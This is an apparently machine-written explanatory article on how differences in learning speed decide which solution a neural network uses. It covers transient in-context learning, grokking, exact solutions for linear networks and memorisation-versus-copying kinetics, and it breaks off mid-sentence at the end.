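# Fast-learned and finally preferred solutions in neural networks: how differences in learning speed decide which one a network uses, and when

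## Two solutions that learn at different speeds

A neural network can often solve its training task in more than one way. A network that labels photographs may memorise the label of every photograph in its training set, or it may learn features that all photographs of a class share, which will also work on new photographs. Both solutions give the right answers during training, but one takes more training to learn than the other. In many experiments, a network uses the quickly learned solution for a while and later switches to one that fits the training task more closely. The two can give different answers on new inputs, so the finished network's behaviour can depend on when training stops.

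Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start at random values. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the *training loss*, a number that is larger when the network's answers are worse. *Gradient descent* then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its basic form, it changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the loss depends on that weight.

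When the task is to pick one label out of many, the network gives each label a raw score, its *logit*, and a fixed formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. It reaches zero only when p is exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. A network that answers every training example correctly can therefore still lower its loss by giving the correct labels higher probabilities, so its weights keep changing. The network can switch between solutions during this stage while training accuracy stays at 100%.

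A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as finding an earlier copy of the current item. One network can contain several circuits that contribute to the same answer. Many training runs also add a penalty on large weights, called *weight decay* or L2 regularisation, which steadily shrinks every weight that does not help the network fit the data.

The *fast-learned solution* is the one that lowers the loss first. The *asymptotically preferred solution* is the one training settles on if it runs long enough, because its total loss, including penalties, is lower. The *crossover time* is the point in training when the slower solution replaces the faster one. Either solution may be the one that memorises. If one solution is both learned faster and preferred in the long run, there is no crossover.

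### Two loss curves

A toy example shows what sets the crossover time. Suppose that after t steps the fast-learned solution has loss 0.1 + 0.9e^(−t/10) and the slow one has loss e^(−t/100). Both losses start at 1. The fast solution's loss drops within a few dozen steps but never gets below 0.1, while the slow solution's loss approaches zero. The last column gives the loss of a slow solution with twice the timescale, e^(−t/200).

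| Steps | Fast solution | Slow solution, timescale 100 | Slow solution, timescale 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 230 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 460 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The first two curves cross where e^(−t/100) reaches 0.1, at t = 100 × ln 10, or about 230. Doubling the slow timescale doubles the crossover time to about 460. Changing the fast timescale from 10 to 20 hardly affects the crossover time, because the fast solution still settles at its floor long before t = 230. The crossover time depends on the logarithm of the floor, so halving the floor to 0.05 only moves the crossing to about 300. If the floor is zero, the curves never cross and the fast solution stays ahead.

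The toy model leaves out how the two solutions affect each other. In a real network, both add to the same logits and share one loss, so each changes the other's gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's logit is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of that label, and the gradient for every circuit that adds to that logit includes this factor. Early in training, p is near 0 and the factor's size is close to 1. Once the fast-learned solution has raised p to 0.99, the size is 0.01, and a slower circuit that adds to the same logit receives about a hundredth of the earlier signal. The fast solution's success can therefore slow down the slow one. The two may also share parts, in which case progress on one helps the other. The toy model also doesn't explain why the fast solution would disappear after the crossing, since that solution's curve stays at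 0.1.

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

The usual example of such a switch comes from *transformers*, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of items. Its attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and its MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. *In-context learning* (ICL) means solving a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights, as when a language model uses an invented word correctly after two examples in the prompt. *In-weights learning* (IWL) means solving a task from associations stored in the weights during training, as when a language model names the capital of France.

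In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) designed a task that either kind of learning can solve. It uses Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reused the design and trained for up to a hundred times as long.

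A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight show the same character as the query. Three more show one other character, so repeating the most common label does not work. Sequences with such clusters are *bursty*. Every character keeps its label throughout training, so the network can either find the query's character among the eight and copy its label, or ignore the eight and recall the label from its weights. The standard model has 12 layers and an embedding size of 64 (the number of values that represent each item inside the network). It trains on 1,600 character classes with 20 exemplars each, for up to 5 × 10^7 steps. Singh and colleagues ran every experiment with two random seeds. At 32 sequences a step, the longest run uses about 1.6 billion sequences, out of more than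 10^27 possible ones. Whole sequences therefore almost never repeat, but single images and their labels recur constantly, so the network can memorise them.

Two tests distinguish the strategies. The ICL test shows the network four images from each of two classes and randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to the classes in every sequence. Stored associations can't predict these labels, so any accuracy above chance (50%) must come from the context. The IWL test keeps the training labels but leaves the query's class out of the context, so the network can't copy the label from a matching image. Chance accuracy on this test is 1 in 1,600.

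ICL accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as IWL accuracy slowly rose. The training loss fell throughout. This pattern, in which an ability appears during training and later disappears while the training loss still falls, is called *transience*. ICL is the fast-learned solution, and IWL, which relies on stored labels, is the asymptotically preferred one. Chan and colleagues had stopped at 5 × 10^5 steps, before the peak, and had seen no fading on fully bursty data. They did see ICL fade on less bursty data, where fading is easier to explain because some sequences lack the query's class in their context, and only IWL can solve those. On fully bursty data, ICL fades even though it can solve every training example.

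Two seeds is a small sample, but other groups have since found the same pattern. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained models on the fully bursty task with four seeds for 4 × 10^7 steps and found that ICL rose early, then gradually declined as IWL improved. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) used different data, with two context examples instead of eight and classes split into 20 frequent and 1,603 rare ones. ICL appeared on the rare classes first and again became transient as training data grew.

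Singh and colleagues then varied nearly everything in the set-up. Among the changes to the data, the number of classes had the clearest effect. The number of classes is one form of *task diversity* (K), the number of distinct items or tasks in the training set that a network could memorise. Increasing the classes from 1,600 to 12,800 by adding rotated and mirrored characters raised the peak of ICL and made the decline gentler. Increasing the exemplars per class from 10 to 15 to 20 also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 image-label pairs, 12,800 classes of 20 exemplars preserved ICL better than 1,600 classes of 160. A likely reason is that each class appears less often when there are more classes, so its label takes longer to memorise, while copying from the context works the same way for every class.

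The skew of the class frequencies also affects ICL. In a Zipfian distribution, which word frequencies in natural language roughly follow, the frequency of the class at rank x is proportional to x^(−α). With α = 1, ICL peaked much later and its decline was shallow. With α = 2, ICL never appeared, presumably because a handful of memorised classes covered most of the training sequences. Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of words in Meta's LLaMA language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five. ICL was weaker with these embeddings, and from one random start it did not emerge at all. Whenever it did emerge, it faded, and it did so sooner than with images.

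Depth made no consistent difference. An 18-layer model had a lower peak than the 12-layer one, and the decline was about as steep at every depth. (Depth may have some effect, since a four-layer network in the later experiment by Kapl and colleagues kept ICL about as well as variants that outperformed the 12-layer network.) Greater width, in the form of larger embedding sizes, gave higher peaks and gentler declines. To find out why, Singh and colleagues trained separate networks on sequences that only ICL can solve and on sequences that only IWL can solve. Extra width consistently improved only IWL. They argue that if width mainly strengthens IWL and ICL still lasts longer, the extra width must have reduced competition between the two circuits. This inference is indirect, and they offer it as preliminary.

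The strongest remedy was an L2 penalty. At moderate strengths, ICL no longer declined within the run, and IWL instead rose slightly and then faded. Above a strength of 10^−4, the penalty interfered with the task itself. ICL became transient again, and IWL never developed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights than the IWL circuit. If so, the penalty changes which solution has the lower total loss, rather than only postponing the crossover. The runs cannot prove this, because a crossover after 5 × 10^7 steps would look the same as no crossover. ICL on fully bursty data had also looked permanent at 5 × 10^5 steps.

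They also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. ICL remained transient when they applied it to the attention layers alone, but lasted longer when they applied it to the MLP layers or to the image encoder that feeds the transformer. The result fits earlier work that located stored facts in the MLP layers, since a penalty there should weaken memorised labels most.

The strategy that replaces ICL is called IWL, but it still depends partly on the context. An appendix to the 2023 paper describes a variant of the IWL test that puts the correct label in the context, next to the wrong image. The networks did better on this variant, which suggests that they partly copy labels. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, followed this up in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers and found almost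 no pure IWL. By the end of training, the network recalled which label belonged to the query, using associations stored in its weights, but it needed that label to be present in the context. They named this hybrid *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

The same work includes a mathematical model in which the two solutions share a loss. Leaving aside a term for competition, the loss has the form (L_fast + μ) × L_slow, so the gradient on the slow solution shrinks as the fast one improves. The constant μ corresponds to the toy's floor of 0.1, and with μ = 0 the network keeps the fast solution permanently. ICL normally has to match two different drawings of a character, which may make its predictions a little less certain than those from stored labels. Singh and colleagues therefore tried making the relevant context images identical to the query. ICL then persisted in the small model and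 showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer set-up of 2023.

### Which solution comes first

On Omniglot, the fast-learned solution is the one that works on new labels, and long training replaces it with memorised associations. In arithmetic tasks the order can be reversed, with memorisation coming first. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all equations as training data. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 10^3 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out equations until 10^5 steps, and its accuracy on them approached perfection only near 10^6. The *memorisation time*, the training needed to fit the training items, was about a thousandth of the *generalisation time*, the training needed to perform well on unseen ones. This pattern, in which good performance on unseen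 data arrives long after the network has fitted the training data, is called *grokking*.

One explanation is that the general rule needs smaller weights than a table of memorised answers, and weight decay did reduce the amount of data that the networks of Power and colleagues needed. But they ran the modular-division example without weight decay, so grokking does not require an explicit penalty on large weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking outside neural networks, in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. The length of the delay also depends on more than the task. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic-style problems where it is most dramatic.

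Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, match the Omniglot result. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that these models produce good new images first and copies of their training images later. Even within one task, the order may depend on the data. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), memorisation slows down as the data become more diverse, while the generalising circuit forms at about the same time regardless.

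The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives a reason to expect that the solution a network learns faster will often be the more general one. A solution that works for many examples gets frequent and consistent gradient updates, while a fact about a single example gets few. Grokking is an exception, since the network memorizes before it generalizes, so any account of learning speed has to cover both orders.

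Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether there are two solutions at all. They trained kernel machines, which combine fixed features and cannot form circuits, on a task in which each sequence gives noisy examples of a hidden linear rule, drawn during training from a finite pool. With more training data, these machines first learned the average rule, then came close to the general method, which works for any rule, and then made finer corrections that pulled every prediction towards the nearest rule in the pool. Error on new rules fell and then rose again, as in transience, although no parts of the machine were competing. On this view, the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. Transformers on the same task were consistent with this view in one respect, because they memorised much later when Turnbull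 and Simon removed the higher-order statistical detail from the pool of rules while keeping its size. The kernel result shows that transience does not require rival circuits, but it does not rule them out in networks that can form them. It also does not explain grokking, in which the network memorises the training data long before it generalises.

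## Why some solutions are learned sooner: models that can be solved exactly

A few networks are simple enough that researchers can calculate how long each part of a solution takes to learn. The simplest is linear regression, in which one layer of weights predicts the output as a weighted sum of the inputs and gradient descent lowers the squared error. Suppose the inputs vary independently along several directions. Along a direction with variance λ (an eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix), the error in the network's weight shrinks to e^(−λt/τ) of its starting value after time t, where τ is one over the learning rate. The error takes 0.69τ to halve when λ is 1 and 6.9τ when λ is 0.1.

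A single layer therefore learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. It learns fastest at the start, when the error is largest, so its learning curve has no plateau. If every λ is 1, the layer learns every direction at the same rate, however strongly each input predicts the output. Adding a second layer changes both results.

### Two weights multiplied together

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of networks with hidden layers but no nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently. They assumed that every λ is 1 and split the task into *modes*. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its strength s is a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix. For example, when the data describe items in a family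 tree, the modes that separate the main branches are stronger than those that separate the smaller branches.

For suitable starting weights, the modes do not affect each other. Each one then behaves like a chain of two weights, a and b, whose product u = ab has to reach s. The loss is proportional to (s − ab)², and gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The rate at which a changes contains b as a factor, and the reverse. While both weights are near zero, neither moves much. As one grows, the other's gradient grows too, so learning speeds up until u comes close to s. If a and b start equal, the two equations combine into one:

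τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Its solution, with u₀ as the starting value of u, is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).

The product reaches half of its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀). With u₀ = 0.001, this time is about 1.9τ for a mode of strength 2 and 3.5τ for a mode of strength 1. The table shows what share of its final strength each mode has reached, with a single weight that starts at zero for comparison.

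| Time | One weight, any s | Two weights, s = 1 | Two weights, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1τ | 63% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 2τ | 86% | 5% | 60% |
| 3τ | 95% | 29% | 99% |
| 4τ | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| 5τ | 99% | 96% | 100% |

At 2τ, the network has learned more than half of the stronger mode and barely begun to learn the weaker one. If training stopped then, the network's output would depend almost entirely on the stronger pattern, even though both patterns are in the data and the network can represent both.

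Smaller starting weights delay learning and separate its stages more clearly. For s = 1, cutting u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the time to half strength, from 3.5τ to 6.9τ. The same cut widens the gap between the two modes from 1.6τ to 3.3τ.

In longer chains, learning time depends more strongly on the starting value u₀. For L equal weights in a row, the equation becomes τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u). With three weights and s = 1, the time to half strength is about 9τ for u₀ = 0.001 and about 99τ for u₀ = 0.000001. In very deep chains, the delay grows in proportion to 1/u₀. Depth need not slow learning if the product starts large. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Training time grew with depth when the layers started with ordinary random weights, but not when each layer started as a random orthogonal matrix, which keeps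 the whole product near full strength.

They also checked the two-weight formula against networks that start from small random weights, where the modes do compete at first. On a task with 32 input patterns and 1,000 output features, the formula came close to the learning curves of both a linear network and a tanh network. They warned that the agreement for the tanh network probably depends on the task.

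Attention layers also multiply weights together. The query and key weights together set how much each position takes from earlier ones, and other weights determine what each position passes on. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model whose weights all start at a small size ε. In the first stage, which lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/ε), two other weight matrices grow into a simple pattern while the query and key weights stay near ε. The gradient on the query and key weights has no first-order term near zero, so they can't start growing until other parts of the network have grown.

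Solutions that use attention are not always slow to learn, since ICL on Omniglot was learned before IWL. Learning speed also depends on how much training signal each solution receives.

### From one plateau to the next

When several modes start small, the loss falls in steps. For two modes of strengths 2 and 1, both with u₀ = 0.000001, the loss starts at (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5. It drops to about 0.5 around 3.6τ, when the network learns the stronger mode. It stays near that level until the network learns the weaker mode around 6.9τ, and then falls to zero.

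Each plateau lies near a *saddle point*, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. One saddle has all the weights at zero, and another has the stronger mode fully learned and the weaker one at zero. Near a saddle, the weights grow exponentially along the downhill directions but start near zero, so the network needs time to leave. Researchers call this sequence *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

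Recent theory extends this beyond linear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give a single explanation of why fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks first learn solutions that need few units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) and then add more. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how deep networks leave the saddle at zero. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) Along the best escape route, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, or at least twice as large at layer 16, so one pattern dominates the deeper layers. The first solution that such a network learns should therefore be simple.

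For nonlinear targets, the learning time also depends on whether the network can build up the solution in small steps. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures this with a number called the *leap*, which is smaller for more hierarchical targets. The paper conjectures that learning time grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is below 2, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, increasing the leap from 2 to 3 would make learning about a hundred times slower. The paper proves a version of this conjecture for some two-layer networks.

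The formula for independent modes works less well when the parts of a solution affect each other. *Position* (2025), which argues for solving simple layered models before complicated ones, treats a network's skills as separate modes, with frequent skills learned first. After calibration on the first skill alone, its model tracked when later skills appeared in a two-layer ReLU network trained on sparse parity problems. In these problems, the network has to report whether a few particular bits contain an odd number of ones.

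*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a similar network trained on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If the modes were learned independently, the rare task would take about ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to learn it just as it finished the frequent one. This may be because the network was trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak signal can produce large steps once a strong one has died away.

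*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyses a model with several attention heads, in a task where some past positions matter more than others. Training also moves from saddle to saddle here, but the heads interact, and a calculation that treated them as independent, or froze some weights while others trained, would miss important features of the process. The connection is even weaker for realistic transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that nobody has fully established that attention heads specialise through saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It also notes that a sharp change in a model's behaviour can come from many heads that each change gradually, so a sudden drop in the loss is weak evidence for an escape from a saddle.

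### The race between pathways

Modes in the basic linear network handle different parts of a task, but studying which of two complete solutions a network learns first requires a model with more than one route to the same answer. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, built such a model from linear networks with *gates*, which switch pathways on or off for each example. Each pathway is linear, but the whole network can compute nonlinear functions because different examples use different pathways.

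Their main example has M kinds of input and M kinds of output, and the network must translate any kind of input into any kind of output. It could use a dedicated pathway for each of the M² combinations, or it could convert all inputs into a common internal format and produce every output from that. Both solutions reach zero training error, but only the second works on combinations that never occurred in training.

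The shared solution learns faster because more of the training examples update its weights. If P combinations use the same hidden pathway, the hidden layer learns at a speed proportional to P, and the input and output layers learn at a speed proportional to √P. With M = 10, full sharing means P = 100. At equal weights and equal error, the hidden layer then learns 100 times faster than it would with dedicated pathways, and the input and output layers learn 10 times faster.

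A small difference in speed can decide such a race almost completely. Suppose that two pathways both start at 0.001 and together have to add up to 1, and that one grows at twice the rate of the other:

τ du₁/dt = 4u₁(1 − u₁ − u₂) and τ du₂/dt = 2u₂(1 − u₁ − u₂).

Dividing one equation by the other shows that u₂ always equals √(0.001 × u₁). When the sum reaches 1, the fast pathway supplies 0.969 of the answer and the slow one 0.031. Both then stop changing because no error remains. If they start at 0.000001 instead, the slow pathway ends at 0.001.

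The advantage of sharing depends on how many of the combinations the training data cover. In simulations with M = 10, the shared solution won reliably once training covered about 40% of them. Saxe and colleagues also tested real images, rotating them to make different kinds of input and permuting the outputs. This gave 1,600 tasks on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 10,000 on MNIST. On both datasets, accuracy on untrained combinations became nearly perfect when training covered about 40% of all combinations. The starting weights had to be small. Networks with large starting weights still fitted the training data but failed on new combinations, because their random starting features were rich enough to fit the data without changing much.

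The race gives a mechanism for the idea that a network learns a general solution quickly because many examples support it, but it does not explain grokking. The model also does not explain how a network acquires its gates, which Saxe and colleagues set by hand for each task.

### Learned first and kept

None of these linear models explains why a network would replace its first solution. In the two-weight equation, u rises towards s and never falls, so the network keeps each mode it has learned. In the model with competing pathways, the faster pathway removes the error that could have trained the slower one.

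This is also true when the hidden layer is too small to hold all the modes. The only stable end state then contains the strongest modes, which are also the ones the network learns first if all modes start from equally small weights. The fast-learned solution is therefore part of the asymptotically preferred one, and there is no crossover. These models explain the order in which solutions are learned, but not why a later solution would displace an earlier one.

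### A feature learned early and lost later

Some nonlinear networks do lose what they learned first. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, trained repeatedly on the same n examples. Each example has d random input values and a label that depends on the input's position along one direction, plus noise. The network can lower its training loss by finding that direction and then lower it further by memorising the noise. In the calculation, n, d and m are all very large, and the ratio n/(md) is fixed. The main example uses a ratio of 0.3, or about three weights per training example.

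Suppose the output weights, which combine the hidden neurons into an answer, start at a moderate size that does not depend on m. Training then has three phases. First, the network learns the direction in a time that does not depend on m, and its training and test errors fall together. Then, for a long period, the training error falls slowly and the test error hardly changes. Finally, when the training time becomes comparable to m, the training error falls toward zero and the test error rises. The hidden neurons' alignment with the direction also shrinks to the order of 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this *feature unlearning*. The final test error is the same as that of a method whose features do not depend on the data.

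The output weights cause the long delay. Their average size must reach the order of √m for the network to fit noise, but after the first phase it initially grows at a rate of only about 1/m. The rest of the network adjusts quickly to their current size. Overfitting therefore starts later in wider networks, at a time roughly proportional to m. But because n/(md) is fixed, a wider network in this comparison also trains on proportionally more data, so the result does not isolate the effect of width.

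Here too, if the output weights start large, at the order of √m, the network largely skips the first phase, in which it would have found the solution that generalises. It quickly finds the best linear fit, and its hidden neurons then move in ways that help fit the noise but are unrelated to the useful direction.

Montanari and Urbani derived these phases with a method from statistical physics that is exact only for a simplified, Gaussian version of the network. Simulations of two-layer networks with 200 inputs followed the predicted curves well. They rigorously proved only that overfitting stays small for times well below m^(1/4), where m is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, m^(1/4) is 10, while the predicted onset of overfitting is on the order of 10,000, ignoring constants.

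A much smaller network can also perform well on new inputs first and memorise later, as the diffusion models of Bonnaire and colleagues do. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a minimal nonlinear network trained on 100 examples for two million steps stayed on a plateau, then moved to a nearly optimal solution and finally to one that overfits. Early training was almost the same with and without noise in the labels, so the noise mattered only late in training.

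A network can lose a feature it has learned even when it receives fresh examples at every step and so has nothing to memorise. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies this in a two-layer network. In the limit of a very wide network, two numbers describe training: *R*, the alignment of the hidden neurons with the useful direction, and *a*, the size of the output weights. At first *R* changes quickly while *a* barely moves. Then both drift slowly along a curve, and the direction of the drift determines whether the network keeps or loses the feature.

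The loss can keep falling while the feature fades, for example when the target's linear part is 1 and its quadratic part is −1. In the wide limit, the network's linear part has size aR and its quadratic part has size aR². The network can match the target's linear part, but its quadratic part always has the wrong sign. It can reduce this error by making a larger and R smaller, which shrinks aR² while aR approaches 1. Applying the equations of Imai and colleagues to this case with a near 1, we find that R first settles at about 0.19. R then falls along the slow curve to 0.07 when a reaches 10 and to 0.01 when a reaches 100. The loss at these three points is 1.40, 1.15 and 1.02.

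More generally, they found that a stronger nonlinear part in the data promotes unlearning and that larger initial output weights reduce it. In this model and in Montanari and Urbani's, the feature fades within the same neurons that learned it. Neither model contains two mechanisms, so one cannot replace the other, as happens when a transformer stops copying labels from the context and starts recalling them.

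## The view that learning rates decide which solution appears

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, analysed a network with an attention layer that can copy a label from the context and an MLP that can memorise labels. Whether the network copies or memorises depends on how many items there are to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy argue that it turns to copying when memorising takes longer than learning to copy, even if it has room to store every label. Another explanation is that it turns to copying when it runs out of room.

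### The task and the network

Before training, Nguyen and Reddy generated K items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and gave each item a fixed random label, +1 or −1. A training sequence contains N of these items with their labels, followed by a target item whose label the network must predict. N is 100 unless they varied it. The target always appears among the N items, so the network can either copy its label from the context (ICL) or recall it from the weights (IWL).

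The ICL test uses new items, and the IWL test leaves the target out of the context, as on Omniglot. Chance accuracy is 50% on both.

This is a simplified version of the Omniglot task. The target is identical to its copy in the context, and each item shares a position with its label, so a single attention layer can find the copy and read its label. The network has one attention layer, followed by a three-layer MLP with a hidden width of 512.

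The outcome changed at around K = 10,000. With far fewer items, the network memorised the labels and never learned to copy. With far more, it learned to copy and showed no memorisation. During training, ICL accuracy stayed at chance for a while and then jumped to nearly 100%.

### Reducing attention to two numbers

The trained network is hard to analyse because the output of its attention layer passes through the MLP. Nguyen and Reddy therefore built a *minimal model* in which the attention layer and the MLP work in parallel. The MLP receives only the target item and produces one logit, and the attention layer produces another. The model adds the two logits and applies σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to the sum to get the probability that the label is +1.

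They also reduced the attention layer to two trainable numbers, β and w. β controls how strongly the target attends to a matching item, and w controls how much the labels it reads count towards the answer. If different items have nothing in common, the target's copy gets weight e^β and each of the other N − 1 items gets weight 1, so the copy's share of the attention is e^β/(e^β + N − 1). With N = 100, this share is 1% at β = 0, 50% at β = 4.6 and 95% at β = 7.5. The model has learned ICL when β and w are both large.

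Both w and β start near zero, so the attention layer at first outputs roughly the plain average of the N labels, multiplied by w. The target's own label has weight e^β in this average, so the attention logit is shifted towards the correct label by we^β/N on average. The other labels are random and add noise with a variance of about w²/N.

How much the lean lowers the loss depends on what the MLP already knows. Let φ be the MLP's logit in favour of the correct label, and let ⟨ ⟩ stand for an average over the K items. The MLP alone gives the wrong label a probability of σ(−φ), and the average of this probability is

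c₁ = ⟨σ(−φ)⟩.

A small push towards the correct label lowers the loss by c₁ times the size of the push. The noise raises the loss a little, because cross-entropy increases more when a logit moves the wrong way than it decreases when the logit moves the right way. This cost is c₁c₂w²/(2N), where c₂ = 1 − ⟨σ(−φ)²⟩/c₁ lies between 0 and 1. Together,

loss ≈ (loss of the MLP alone) − (c₁/N)(we^β − c₂w²/2).

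Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that number rises, which gives

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β.

Time here is proportional to the number of training steps, with a constant that the model does not fix.

Both rates contain the factor c₁/N. N appears because a longer context dilutes the one useful label, and c₁ is the error that the MLP has not yet removed. c₁ starts at about 1/2, because an untrained MLP performs at chance, and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. c₂ also changes, from about 1/2 towards 1, but this matters less. In this model, memorisation therefore slows ICL only by reducing the loss that remains for the attention layer to learn from, not by taking weights from that layer or disturbing what it computes. The attention layer's share of the loss is only of order 1/N at this stage, so until ICL appears,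 the MLP memorises almost as if it were alone.

If the MLP has learned nothing, c₁ and c₂ stay at 1/2. With N = 100 and both numbers starting at zero, the equations then give:

| Time | w | β | Attention on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 2% |
| 250 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 270 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 16% |

The copy's share of attention takes 200 units of time to double and then grows about fourfold in the last 20. Each number speeds up the other's growth, as in the two-weight chain of Saxe and colleagues, and the exponential makes the final rise much steeper. The equations assume that e^β is far smaller than N, so they describe how the network approaches ICL but not how it finishes learning it.

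### How long it takes to learn copying

To get a formula for this time, Nguyen and Reddy dropped the term c₂w, which is small at first. Dividing one equation by the other then gives dβ/dw = w. If w starts at zero and β starts at β₀, it follows that w = √(2(β − β₀)), and the equation for β becomes

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)√(2(β − β₀)) e^β.

Because of the exponential, β reaches infinity in a finite time. Integrating from β₀ to infinity gives

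2∫c₁ dt = N√(2π) e^(−β₀).

If c₁ stays at 1/2, the left side is simply the elapsed time. The time to learn ICL without any memorisation is therefore

t_ICL ≈ N√(2π) e^(−β₀),

or about 2.5N when β₀ is zero. Solving the full equations numerically gives about 2.7N, so dropping the term makes the estimate less than 10% too low.

In the formula, the time to learn ICL is proportional to the length of the context and depends exponentially on β₀, the starting value of β. Lowering β₀ by 0.5 lengthens the time by 65%, while raising it by 0.5 shortens the time by 39%. If β₀ follows a bell curve across random starts, most runs learn ICL at similar times and a few learn it very late. When β₀ is strongly negative, the time depends on it more steeply, as Ne^(−2β₀).

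### The race against memorisation

In an actual run, c₁ falls while β and w are growing. Nguyen and Reddy track this with the integral

I_K(t) = 2∫c₁ dt, taken from the start of training to time t.

The integral works like a clock for the attention layer. The clock keeps normal time while the MLP knows nothing and slows down as the MLP memorises. ICL appears when the clock reads t_ICL. If the clock never gets that far, ICL never appears, so the condition for ICL is

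t_ICL < I_K(∞).

I_K(∞) can serve as a measure of how long the MLP takes to memorise K items. Suppose c₁ falls as ½e^(−t/T), so that the clock stops at T. If t_ICL is 250, ICL appears at time 288 when T is 1,000, at 347 when T is 500, at 538 when T is 300 and at 847 when T is 260. It never appears when T is 250 or less. ICL appears late only when T is slightly above t_ICL, so most runs should either learn ICL fairly soon or not at all.

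The condition separates two kinds of network, and it does not involve the loss that either solution would eventually reach. If the MLP cannot memorise all K items, c₁ never reaches zero and I_K(t) grows without limit, so ICL always appears eventually. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network *capacity-constrained*. Its threshold is the smallest K that the MLP cannot hold. If I_K(∞) is finite, the network is rate-limited, a case Nguyen and Reddy call *differential learning kinetics*. Its threshold K* is the number of items at which I_K(∞) equals t_ICL. Above K*, the network learns to copy even though it could have memorised every item.

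The data can also make the integral diverge. If item frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, the rare items that the MLP has not memorised dominate the loss and keep c₁ high. This fits the slow fading of ICL on Omniglot when the exponent was 1.

Even if the MLP can label every training item correctly, ICL may still appear unless c₁ falls fast enough. If c₁ fell only as 1/t, the integral would grow logarithmically without limit. ICL could then appear extremely late, in a network that had labelled every training item correctly for most of its training.

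### How memorisation time grows with the number of items

The minimal model does not predict how c₁ falls, and Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory that does. They therefore measured it, by training MLPs without attention to memorise between 500 and 50,000 items. c₁ fell fast enough for I_K(∞) to be finite across this range, which extends to five times the observed threshold of about 10,000. By their criterion, the network is rate-limited. They also found that

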